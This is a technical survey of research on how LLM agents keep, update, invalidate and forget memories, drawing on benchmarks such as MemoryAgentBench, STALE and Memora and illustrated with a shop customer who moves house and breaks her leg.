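MemoryAgentBench, a test of agent memory, includes a task called FactConsolidation that seems well suited to a rule of preferring the newest fact. The agent gets a long list of numbered facts, some of which appear again later with a different value, and is told that newer facts have larger numbers. Some questions need only one fact, while multi-hop questions need several in sequence. On lists of about 262,000 tokens, the best memory or search system got 54% of the single-fact questions right, and none of the 22 systems compared got more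 than 7% of the multi-hop questions right. Mem0 scored 18% on single-fact questions and Zep scored 7%, even though Zep is designed for facts that change.

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, looked for the cause by testing GPT-4o-mini on single-fact questions. The model was right 67.2% of the time when it answered directly from ten retrieved facts. When it first listed only the facts that matched the question, accuracy rose to 78.0% if ordinary code then chose the fact with the largest number, and to 76.0% if the model chose. The model could therefore usually apply the rule once it had a list of matching facts. Most of the gain came from making the list first, or from the accompanying changes to the prompt and settings.

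However, the newer facts in FactConsolidation are false. They come from MQuAKE, whose edits contradict the real world, so the answer key may give the wrong headquarters for a well-known company. A model that gives the real one is marked wrong, so a low score may reflect what the model learned in training more than a fault in its memory. Reddy and Challaram checked about 30 wrong answers and attributed only about 10% to causes that include real-world knowledge. Confusing one subject with another was more common. But code made the final choice in these runs, so the model's own knowledge had little chance to affect the answers. It may have more effect when the model answers directly. The problem doesn't arise with facts the model never learned, such as a customer's address.

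The rule also did no better than direct answering on 45 of LongMemEval's update questions, getting 26 right compared with 29. One question asked for the previous value, but the rule always returns the newest.

The rule can also fail when old information arrives late. Suppose that in March the shop imports a January email in which the customer gives her Boston address. If the system dates facts by when they arrive, Boston becomes the newest address again. Dating the address by when the email was sent would prevent this.

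If the customer moves back to Boston in May, choosing the fact with the latest date gives the right answer only if the agent saves her second "I live in Boston". Vinayaka tested a rule-based program that treated exact repeats as duplicates, so it would ignore this message and keep Austin as her current city. Mem0's current version also compares new facts with similar old ones to avoid duplicates, so it could make the same mistake.

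Vinayaka's rule-based program correctly labelled the status of 81% of memories, such as current or superseded. When it passed ambiguous cases to a language model, accuracy was 80% with GPT-4o-mini, 86% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 90% with Claude Sonnet 5. Using a language model for ambiguous cases can therefore improve accuracy, but a weak model may not help.

Neither approach works well if the system extracts facts badly. On multi-hop FactConsolidation questions, GPT-4o-mini often grouped facts about different things together. The rule then kept the fact with the largest number and deleted the others, including some needed to answer the question. Accuracy was 4%, compared with 9% when the system kept everything. After Vinayaka had the model split each question into steps, the rule raised accuracy from 14% to 28%. But Vinayaka had adjusted the instructions using those same questions. On 50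 new multi-hop questions, accuracy was 8% whether the system applied the rule or kept everything.

A system can also combine the two approaches by using both dates and a model's judgment. On LongMemEval's update questions, Qin and Lu had a model decide only whether two similar messages gave different values for the same fact. If they did, the system dropped the message with the earlier date. Zhou and colleagues ask a model to judge only when neither the strength of the evidence nor the dates settle the conflict. Both methods would still fail on a static conflict in which the newer statement is wrong and nothing marks it as weaker evidence.

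### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Some agents regularly rewrite their memories to keep them short. *What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts that when an agent does this without keeping the originals, errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites, because a mistake in one version affects what the agent retrieves and writes next.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when agents repeatedly rewrite their own lessons about how to solve problems. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then went through the puzzles again with the correct solutions and revised its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the puzzles when it used those lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it solved every puzzle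 even after 50 rounds. The damage therefore seems to come from revising in small steps rather than from rewriting itself.

On a larger set of 33 puzzles, with ten repetitions, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped unrelated puzzles together, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and wrote lessons that fitted only the puzzles it had seen.

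Newer models showed a milder decline when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without memory, 80% at its best with memory, and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then 48%, so it still did better with memory than without. Part of these declines may be due to chance, since the researchers picked out the highest score afterwards, and a lucky high score is likely to be followed by a lower one.

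Keeping the original records worked better than summarising them. When the agents could choose, they mostly kept the records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every round. Taking away the option to summarise made no difference. But the records keep growing, so Zhang and colleagues expect that agents will eventually need a reliable way to summarise them.

Simple personal facts can also change when an agent rewrites its memories. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracks stored memories through repeated extraction and merging. With each round, more of them were wrong about when an event happened, or about whether it was still planned or had already taken place. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. When the researchers replaced a correct memory with a distorted one, three models' failure rates on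 questions that depended on it rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing the memory raised them by 93 to 99.5 points, so a distorted memory was almost as bad as none.

The same thing could happen to the shop's customer if she had only said "I'm thinking of moving to Austin" and the agent gradually changed this to "moved to Austin" in its notes. If the agent had kept her original message, it could reread it before sending the next parcel.

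## Finding the other memories that a change makes invalid

When the customer moves from Boston to Austin, other facts about her change along with her address. The agent may have noted that a neighbour takes in her parcels and that she passes a parcel locker on her way to work. Neither note contains an address, so a system that replaces Boston with Austin will leave both unchanged, and she is unlikely to think of correcting them herself.

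### Conflicts that nobody mentions

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict and defines it by two conditions. First, a new message, combined with common knowledge, makes an earlier belief invalid. Second, no message since the one that the belief came from, including the new one, says that the belief is wrong or out of date. "I no longer live in Boston" doesn't qualify, because it says outright which belief to change.

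In a same-attribute conflict, both messages are about the same thing. For example, a user says he lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks her leg. Her message about the leg doesn't mention cycling, so a search for similar memories may miss the one about her commute.

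### The STALE test

Chao and colleagues built a test, also called STALE, from 400 such scenarios, half of each type. Language models wrote the scenarios and people reviewed them. The researchers hid each pair of messages in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, and filtered out anything else that might bear on the change. They then asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

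- The direct question asks whether the old belief still holds, for instance whether the user still cycles to work.
- The false-premise question takes the old belief for granted, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The agent should object.
- The practical question mentions neither message. The user might ask for help planning this week's commute, and the agent should suggest something other than cycling.

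In each table cell, the first figure is for same-attribute conflicts and the second is for propagated conflicts. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, and both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Model or system | Direct | False premise | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% / 25% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 42% / 23.5% | 22.4% |
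| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the plain models. On same-attribute conflicts, it recognised 92% of the outdated beliefs when asked directly but rejected only 30% of the questions that assumed them. Four other models (GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored between 2.6% and 14.6% overall. The memory systems Zep, Mem0, A-MEM and LiCoMemory, also running on GPT-4o-mini, all scored lower than GPT-4o-mini did when it read the history directly, with some irrelevant conversations cut to make it fit.

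The false-premise scores probably understate how well the models would do in ordinary use. The prompt told them to answer accurately but didn't warn them that a question might rest on an outdated belief. The questions also come from a third party who talks about "the user". If the customer herself asked for help maintaining the bike she rides every day, her request would be fairly good evidence that her leg had healed.

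Some scenarios also rely on shaky inferences. In one, a user has grown used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. In the answer key, this means that the user has left Portland, but a holiday would explain it too. The marking partly allows for this on direct questions, where an agent passes if it recognises that the old belief may no longer hold. A language model marked the answers and agreed with people on 95.8% of 240 of them. When it disagreed, it was usually too strict, and it rejected 7 of the 42 practical answers that people accepted.

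Later results on other models are hard to compare with these. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the training method of the same name described earlier, adapts STALE's propagated conflicts to a team setting, where an agent returns after an absence to find that four teammates have changed the shared plans. The best of the simpler methods scored 70% with Gemini 3 Flash, 30% with Qwen3.5-122B and 27% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The paper's own system, which looks for later events that might undermine a stored item and then has a model check each suspected pair, raised the scores to 89%, 52% and 54%. Neither study tested the leading models of autumn 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in them.

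### Why finding the old memory is not enough

Chao and colleagues looked more closely at LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems. When new evidence arrives, LightMem retrieves a few related memories and checks whether they need updating. The outdated memory was among the top three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these outdated memories for an update, so it updated the outdated memory in roughly 2% of all cases. Even a perfect search would have raised this to only about 3%, if LightMem had marked the additional memories at the same rate.

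The old and new memories therefore stayed side by side, and LightMem had to choose between them for each question. For direct and false-premise questions, the 20 memories it retrieved included the new one 77.5% of the time, but the old one ranked first in more than 84% of cases, probably because those questions repeat its subject. Even when LightMem retrieved the new memory, it failed 56% of the direct questions, 79% of the practical ones and 99% of those with a false premise.

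One user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem answered that the user had moved to Austin when asked whether they still lived in Seattle, but it supplied Seattle neighbourhood resources when asked for them. In the search for those resources, the old Seattle memory ranked first and the best Austin memory ranked tenth.

Plain models may also put off the decision. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen models, meaning how strongly a model draws on one part of its input while processing another. The models drew little on the old conversation while reading the new one, but drew on both when they reached the question. Attention doesn't show what causes an answer, but this pattern suggests that the models had not resolved the conflict before reading the question.

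### Deciding when the new message arrives

CUPMEM, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, settles the conflict when the new message arrives. It sorts facts about a user into ten areas, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport", and works as follows:

1. It extracts what has changed from the new conversation and updates memories of the same kind, using operations much like those of the original Mem0.
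2. It predicts which other areas the change could affect. A broken leg is a matter of health, but it could affect transport, so CUPMEM collects memories from there as well. It also collects a limited number from elsewhere, in case the prediction missed something.
3. A language model judges each collected memory and decides whether to keep it, mark it as outdated, replace it, or record that the current situation is unknown.
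4. When a question comes in, CUPMEM works out what the question assumes and checks this against the labels from step 3.

CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall, while LightMem scored 17.8% with the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The model could evidently make many of these judgements when it was given the right memories and the right question.

CUPMEM leads Gemini 3.1 Pro only because of false-premise questions, which step 4 addresses directly. Without them, CUPMEM would average 64% and Gemini 72%. On practical questions, CUPMEM got 32% of the same-attribute cases and 43% of the propagated ones right, compared with Gemini's 71% and 55%. Planning a commute takes more than knowing that the user can't cycle, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak planner. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 of their teamwork episodes, it got 75% of the practical questions right. That run used about two million tokens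 per episode, roughly nine times as many as the simpler methods.

Chao and colleagues designed both the test and the system, but they fixed the ten areas before the evaluation and didn't use the test cases to choose them. They acknowledge that a fixed set of areas limits what CUPMEM can handle. If step 2 doesn't link a change to the right area, the affected memory may never reach the judge.

### Recording the reasons for a belief

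CUPMEM has to work out what is affected each time something changes. An agent could instead record its reasons for each belief when it forms the belief. In 1979, long before language models, Jon Doyle described a program that does this, called a truth maintenance system. It keeps a belief as long as at least one of the reasons for it is valid, and a reason is valid only if everything it relies on still holds. When a belief fails, the program withdraws the beliefs that relied on it, then the beliefs that relied on those, but keeps any that still have another valid reason.

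Suppose the shop's agent has these five memories about the customer, who has settled in Austin:

1. She can ride a bike.
2. She cycles to work (relies on 1).
3. She passes a parcel locker on weekdays (relies on 2).
4. The shop will send her next order to that locker (relies on 3).
5. She likes brightly coloured cycling shoes (relies on none of the others).

She then writes that she has broken her leg, will be in a cast for six weeks, and needs a slipper that fits over it. Memory 1 is no longer true, so a truth maintenance system withdraws 2, 3 and 4. It keeps 5, because her taste in shoes doesn't depend on whether she can ride. A system that instead looked for memories similar to "she can't cycle" might wrongly drop 5 because it mentions cycling and keep 4 because it doesn't.

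Suppose she has also said that her husband works next to the locker and can collect her parcels. The delivery plan then has a second reason, so it stands. Johan de Kleer's 1986 assumption-based system would label the plan with both sets of assumptions that could support it, one including that she can cycle and the other including that her husband can collect. As *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, this lets a program reason about several situations at once. The agent could compare what to do with her parcel if she can cycle and if she can't, without withdrawing anything first.

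Agent memories generally lack such records. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) points out that even Zep, which keeps the dates of each fact, invalidates one fact at a time. If a project's deadline changes, Zep doesn't recheck the meetings and staff assignments that depended on it.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. A language model first decides which memory the new evidence replaces, and the system marks that memory as superseded. The system then follows links from that memory, marking the claims it supported as needing verification and decisions based on those claims as historical only. It deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

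Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. But only PACMI was given a correct graph of which memories depended on which, taken from the test's annotations. The researchers acknowledge this and describe building such a graph from raw text as an unsolved problem.

Following the graph's links also improved the answers less than checking what the questions assumed. When PACMI stopped following the links, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). When it stopped checking the assumptions, it got 50 of the 100 false-premise questions wrong instead of 3. Each case had only six old memories, and the model saw five entries at a time, so it could often work out the consequences without the links. The links might help more with a larger memory. The test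 also had no case in which a dependent memory should be kept, like the delivery plan that the husband's help keeps valid, so it couldn't show whether PACMI withdraws too many memories.

Recording dependencies works best when someone states them. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that publish software. In one simulated history, an agent checks a software library and remembers that it passed. The library uses a model that someone signed with a security key. Twenty-two conversations later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, but doesn't mention the library. Agents with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because of a dependency.

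When Tether, the study's own system, saves a result, it records the exact versions the result relies on. It withdraws the result if any of those versions has failed, even if the search didn't retrieve the record of the failure. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of the unsafe items. Throwing out every saved result after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks. When users stated the dependencies in different conversations from the results, agents with Tether published 9.4% to 22.1% of the unsafe items.

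### When the reasons are common sense

When a customer tells an agent that she cycles to work, she won't think to list everything this depends on, such as her legs being healthy, her still having a bike, and the office staying where it is. The agent has to infer these dependencies, and it can get them wrong. Software, by contrast, often comes with a list of its dependencies, and in a classical truth maintenance system, the program that drew the conclusions also supplied the reasons for them.

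Repairing a withdrawn memory is also less predictable than rebuilding software. *MemShift* (2026) compares agent memory with build systems, which reassemble software after part of it changes. Tracking dependencies helps in build systems because rebuilding from the same parts gives the same result. But a language model that rewrites a delivery plan may write a different one each time or introduce a new mistake.

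The rule for withdrawing beliefs does carry over, including the exception for those with other support. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines that rule with a way of inferring the dependencies. Its system, StateGraph, first picks out pairs of memories that might be connected, for example because they concern the same task or the user said "so" or "because". For each pair, it asks a language model whether the second memory would still hold if the first no longer did and everything else stayed the same.

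If the customer couldn't ride a bike, she wouldn't cycle to work, so StateGraph might treat that link as strict. If she didn't cycle to work, she might still pass the locker, because the bus may take the same road. StateGraph would mark this link as weak and memory 3 as uncertain, without withdrawing the memory. She would probably like bright cycling shoes either way, so there would be no link to memory 5. StateGraph doesn't follow links beyond an uncertain memory, so the plan to use the locker would keep its label. But StateGraph is designed to check what a plan relies on before carrying it out, and it should then ask her whether the locker still suits her. The researchers left out the results of their tests of such decisions because they had lost some of the records.

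They did report how well StateGraph found the affected memories in 50 cases they wrote themselves. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and fall when a system misses an affected memory or wrongly withdraws another. The researchers rebuilt CUPMEM for the comparison.

| Links between the change and the affected memory | StateGraph | CUPMEM, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| One | 82.7 | 75.8 |
| Two | 79.3 | 62.9 |
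| Three or more | 75.1 | 49.1 |

Checking the links mattered because wrongly withdrawing a memory also does harm. When StateGraph marked everything it could reach as outdated, its rate of wrong withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 25.0%. Its weakest step was the first, where the pairs it picked out included only 62.5% of the true dependencies. StateGraph can't use a dependency it missed at this step to find the affected memory.

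This evidence is early because each row of the table covers only 10 to 15 cases, the researchers ran no significance tests, and the same language model proposed and checked the links. StateGraph and the rebuilt CUPMEM scored about the same on STALE (52.0% and 51.7%), where each scenario has a single conflict. On MemoryAgentBench, StateGraph scored 36.6% and the rebuilt CUPMEM 28.1%, but A-MEM beat both with 43.1%. The original CUPMEM scored 68.0% on STALE with a different model, which suggests that results for one design can vary a good deal with the model and implementation.

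### Changes that wear off

The customer's leg will heal. If the agent deletes "she cycles to work" when she breaks it, or replaces it with "she doesn't cycle", it will have turned a six-week injury into a permanent change. The five memories should instead change roughly as follows:

| Memory | During the six weeks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can ride a bike | Suspended | Probably true again |
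| 2. Cycles to work | Suspended | Probably true again |
| 3. Passes the locker | Uncertain | Probably true again |
| 4. Next order goes to the locker | Ask before sending | Use the locker if she confirms |
| 5. Likes bright cycling shoes | Unchanged | Unchanged |

StateGraph can do this because it stores a temporary exception separately from the general fact. CUPMEM and PACMI have no label for a fact that is suspended until a certain date. Both systems keep the text of an outdated memory, but something else would have to prompt the agent to use it again. STALE can't reveal this weakness because its questions are set at times when the new situation still applies, so an agent that permanently forgot about the cycling could get full marks.

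In a classical truth maintenance system, memories 2, 3 and 4 would return as soon as memory 1 did, unless something else had changed. That would be too quick for this customer, because six weeks is only an estimate and she may have come to prefer the bus. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent record its unresolved checks along with the reasons for its beliefs. Here the agent would note that it still needs to ask about the locker, and ask her when she next places an order.

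## Deciding which memories to drop

While the customer's leg heals, the agent still has a note that she cycles to work. It may also have her old Boston address, the size of some boots she returned, and a one-time login code from last spring. The agent can drop a memory by leaving it out of the text the model reads for one answer, or by erasing it from storage so that no later answer can use it. Most arguments for dropping memories support leaving them out, while most objections are to erasing them.

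### How an outdated memory steers an answer

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small open models a question and four numbered statements. In one version, the model saw the newest value of a fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, an older value of the same fact took the place of one unrelated statement. In the prompt, the researchers explained that statements with higher numbers were newer and replaced those with lower numbers.

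Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when the older value was left out. When it was included, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%, and every wrong answer was the older value. The questions come from FactConsolidation, whose newer facts are false, so the models may have favored the older values because of what they learned in training.

On 100 questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% with about four retrieved statements to 32% with about 34, although the newest statement was always included.

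An outdated memory can do more harm if it looks recent. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) had models book a meeting room when a current calendar entry named one room and an old note named another. Qwen3-8B never followed the note when it was plainly old, but followed it every time after the researchers made it look newer and more plausible. Dating the note one day after the calendar entry was enough to cause most of the effect. Trusting a later note can be reasonable, since it may record a real change. But an agent that rewrites its notes and updates their dates could easily make outdated information look new.

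They also separate reliance, which is how often the agent acts on the outdated value, from harm, which is how far accuracy falls compared with having no memory. When only the stored note could answer the question ("book my usual airline"), the agent relied on outdated notes 92% to 100% of the time. Accuracy fell by only 33 to 37 percentage points, because an agent without the note had to guess among three options anyway.

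### When agents ignore the right memory

Outdated memories would matter less if agents reliably used the right value whenever they had it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested whether they do, using agents that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds. In the hardest tasks, a user agrees on a value in one session and revises it in a later one, and the agent must then act on the revised value.

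A memory that searches past sessions by similarity retrieved the revised value for GPT-4.1-mini in 55 sessions, and the agent used it in 30. In other sessions, the agent picked the old value, mixed the two or asked the user. The true count is probably a little above 30, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had written in a different format.

Agents that replaced old values in memory did better than agents that searched past sessions. Across three models and three kinds of task, agents that searched past sessions completed 30% to 95% of the hardest tasks, agents with a store of current facts completed 70% to 100%, and agents with a summary that a model rewrote after each session completed 80% to 100%. In a first round with GPT-4.1-mini, combining the fact store with search worked worse than using the fact store alone, because the search brought back old values. Each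 history had only four to six sessions, so the test couldn't show the damage that builds up when a model rewrites its notes many times.

Mishra and Mishra also planted outdated records in the customer service tasks. When these made up 30% of the records, success with the combined memory fell by 25 points. Only this drop remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

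Not using a memory isn't always a mistake. In some refund tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the revised amount correctly but declined to pay it because the only evidence for the change was the user's word. It asked for a supervisor's confirmation, which a shop might well want.

### Scoring what an agent should have forgotten

Many memory tests check that an answer contains the right facts but don't penalise it for also including outdated ones. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a test that does penalise this. It simulates ten people's conversations with an assistant over a week, a month or three months, with about 2,000 sessions per person in the longest version. Each question comes with a list of what the answer must include and a list of outdated information it must leave out.

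Let P be the share of required items that the answer includes, and A the share of outdated items that it leaves out. Let λ be the number of outdated items divided by the number of items on both lists. The score is then

max(0, P − λ(1 − A)).

Suppose a customer asks for shoe recommendations, and the answer should reflect three current preferences and avoid two old ones, so λ is 0.4. An answer that reflects all three current preferences and one old one scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, instead of the 1 it would score without the penalty.

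Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems on three tasks worth 100 points each. The penalty for using outdated information lowered their scores by an average of 18.2 points out of 300 on the one-week histories and 29.5 on the three-month ones, so the systems used more of it as their memories grew. The penalty also moved Nemori ahead of MemoryOS and A-Mem on the one-month histories.

For models that read the conversations directly, the penalty fell from 32.6 points to 17.8 because the longer histories no longer fit into the model's input. The models lost old and new facts alike, rather than getting better at forgetting. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence of good forgetting unless the score for required items is also high.

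The conversations are artificial, and all six systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, to write their answers. The researchers reviewed 75 wrong answers by hand. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 errors in recommendations, such as suggesting a historical biography to someone who had switched to contemporary fiction. But across all three tasks, 50 of the 75 errors came from finding only some of the memories needed for the answer. An agent that erases memories too freely would make more errors of that kind.

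### Keeping memories without always using them

An agent may need a memory again even when it really is out of date, either to answer a question about the past or because the memory applies again, for example once a customer's injured leg has healed.

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) proposes keeping everything in an archive and choosing what the model should see for each question. In its example, Mira used to work for Acme and now works for Beryl, which is based in Lyon. A language model reads the archive, picks out the facts relevant to the question and assigns each to a slot, such as Mira's employer. If two facts share a slot, the newer one supersedes the older. The older fact is then left out of answers about the present but can still be used to answer questions about the past. Beryl's location has its own slot, so Mira's change of job doesn't affect that fact, however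 old it is.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, this system answered between 74% and 94% of questions correctly on three tests. Letting superseded facts compete with current ones lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 points. Accuracy also fell by 12 to 18 points when the system organised its memories before receiving the question, which is a reason not to decide too early which memories will matter.

The approach takes a lot of compute because the model goes back to the archive for every question. The system also used the tests' category labels to help it recognise questions about the past, and an agent in a shop wouldn't have those labels.

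A test that checks only search results can also count an archive as a failure. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, Yang (2026) passes a memory system only if the dropped fact no longer appears in its top ten results. MemPalace, an archive with no way to delete, failed all 1,000 of the basic cases, while three systems that can delete passed 89% to 99.5%. An archive could still store the Boston address and pass if it left that address out of its results for questions about today.

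### Expiry dates

Many systems drop memories using simple rules that don't require a language model to read the archive. An expiry date suits a fact that has a natural end, such as a login code, a weekend sale or six weeks in a cast. Most facts about a customer have no such date, so designers often drop the ones that go unused instead.

*NeuSymMS* (2026) describes a system in commercial use that deactivates a short-term fact if the agent hasn't used it after 24 hours. A fact becomes long-term once the agent has used it three times. Personal facts and preferences are long-term from the start, so the system clears out clutter but wouldn't remove the Boston address.

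### Decay with age and use

Other systems let memories fade. In *FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026), each memory has a strength between 0 and 1. After t days, the strength is

starting strength × e^(−λt^b)

The exponent b is 0.8 for long-term memories and 1.2 for short-term ones, so short-term memories fade faster after the first day. The rate λ depends on the memory's importance I:

λ = 0.1 × e^(−μI)

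where μ sets how strongly importance slows the decay. Importance is a weighted sum of three numbers: how relevant the memory is to recent conversation, how often the agent has used it, and how new it is. If the agent has used it f times, the second number is f/(1 + f), so the first few uses count most. A memory becomes long-term when its importance reaches 0.7 and short-term when it falls below 0.3.

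Suppose that in January the agent has used the Boston address four times, which gives a usage score of 4/5, or 0.8. If its relevance and newness are also 0.8 and the weights add up to 1, its importance is 0.8 and it counts as long-term. The paper doesn't give a value for μ, but if μ is 1, λ is 0.045, and the address keeps 75% of its strength after 10 days and half after about 31. In practice, it would fade faster than this if the agent stopped using it, because its importance would fall. With an importance of zero, it would lose half its strength in 11.25 days as a long-term memory or 5.02 days as a short-term one.

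Each use also restores part of the lost strength. If a use recovers 40% of what is missing, a stored address at strength 0.5 rises to 0.7. The gain is smaller if the agent has used the memory a lot recently. FadeMem erases a memory when its strength falls below a set level or when it has gone unused for too long.

None of this depends on whether the memory is true. By the time the customer moves in February, the agent may have used the Boston address for several parcels, and those uses protect it. FadeMem deals with the move in a separate step, in which a language model compares the new message with similar memories. If they contradict each other, FadeMem multiplies the older one's strength by

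e^(−ρ × gap)

where ρ sets how harsh the penalty is. The gap is the time between the two memories as a fraction of a fixed period, up to a maximum of 1. With ρ = 2 and the maximum gap, the Boston address would lose 86% of its strength. But if the customer gives a wrong address and corrects it a minute later, the gap is almost zero and the wrong address keeps nearly all its strength.

In a 30-day simulation, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts and Mem0 retained 78.4%, with FadeMem using 55% as much storage. On questions that combine several facts, FadeMem scored 29.4 and Mem0 scored 28.4. When Wei and colleagues switched off parts of FadeMem, its score dropped most, to 13.6, without the step that merges related memories. They didn't test the system without decay, so the results don't show that decay helped.

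An agent can drop a faded memory in stages. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) calculates retention as e^(−t/S), where S grows with use and importance, and moves each memory through stages from active to archived to forgotten. If S is 10 days, a memory stops being active after about two days, moves to the archive after 16 and counts as forgotten after 30. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same type of curve as FadeMem's but measures time since the agent last retrieved the memory, so each retrieval resets that time to zero.

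### Capacity limits

FadeMem also limits memory to 1,000 long-term and 500 short-term items. The simplest way to enforce a limit is to remove the oldest item whenever a new one arrives. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that such rules can discard information that is important but rarely needed. For example, a customer may mention once that latex gives her a rash, and the agent may not need that fact until she orders rubber boots a year later. The survey also cites experiments in which a forgetting curve kept memory small and searches fast but substantially lowered performance.

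A large memory can help an agent if the examples in it are correct. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store their past attempts at tasks and imitate them when similar tasks come up. An agent that answers questions about hospital records got 16.9% right with a fixed set of 100 examples. When it stored every attempt, accuracy fell to 13.0% because it copied its own mistakes. When it stored only correct attempts, accuracy rose to 38.9%, even though its memory grew to about 1,000 examples.

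Storing attempts selectively and deleting those that were rarely retrieved or had led to poor results raised the performance of three agents by an average of 10 points. This method depends on knowing how each task turned out. The researchers used the answer key for their strictest check, but in practice the outcome may not be known right away. For example, a shop may not learn that an address was wrong until a parcel comes back.

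### When the labels are wrong

A memory's age and use are only indirect signs that it is out of date. A system can instead label each memory as current, superseded or expired and drop the ones that are not current. It may still discard a valid memory (a false drop) or keep an invalid one (a false keep).

Vinayaka measured how much these mistakes matter by separating three stages that most tests combine. The resolver labels the memories, the assembly step decides what to put in the prompt, and the generator model writes the answer. If an agent says "Boston" after the move, the resolver may have mislabelled the addresses, or it may have labelled them correctly and the assembly step put both in the prompt anyway.

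The test, ValidityMem-530, has 530 questions and 1,936 stored memories. Each question comes with about ten memories, some relevant and others not. Vinayaka kept the memories and the generator the same and compared three ways of assembling the prompt:

- keep every memory and show no labels
- keep every memory, but show the labels and put the memories in order
- drop memories labelled as superseded or expired, except where a question about the past needs them

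Compared with keeping every memory unlabelled, using perfect labels to drop outdated memories raised accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 58.3% to 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding headings and bullet points without dropping anything made almost no difference for the two smaller models, so the improvement came from removing the outdated memories.

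Vinayaka then replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones, on a subset of 204 questions. With perfect labels, dropping memories raised scores by 18.6 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Haiku and by 23.0 for Sonnet. With about half the labels wrong, it lowered them by 18.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 17.6 for both Haiku and Sonnet.

The table shows a second run with GPT-4o-mini and a new set of random errors. Gains and losses are in percentage points, relative to the model's 62.3% accuracy when it was given everything without labels.

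| Labels that were right | Keep everything, with labels | Drop outdated memories | Needed current facts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +15.7 | +18.1 | 0% |
| 89% | +9.3 | +10.8 | 5.4% |
| 83% | +5.4 | +7.4 | 9.3% |
| 74% | −2.0 | +1.5 | 16.7% |
| 61% | −11.8 | −9.8 | 25.5% |
| 55% | −11.8 | −12.3 | 27.9% |

When 61% of the labels were right, the wrong labels misled the model and accuracy fell by 11.8 points, even though the prompt kept every memory, including all the facts the model needed. If an operator doesn't know how accurate the labels are, it is safer to keep the memories and hide the labels.

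The effect also depended on the kind of question. With perfect labels, dropping memories helped most when a value had changed and then changed back, raising the score by 41 points. When a fact had never changed, the model already answered every question correctly from the full list, so dropping memories could only lower the score. In the run with the most label errors, it lowered the score on those questions by 29 points. There were only 34 questions of each kind.

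Vinayaka introduced the two kinds of mistake separately in tests of Haiku on 150 questions. At a 20% error rate, dropping memories still gained 18.0 points when the errors were false keeps, but only 4.7 when they were false drops. At 40%, it gained 10.7 points with false keeps and lost 3.3 with false drops. A model that sees both addresses may still pick the right one, but if the right one is missing, it can only guess or say it doesn't know.

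### Testing before dropping

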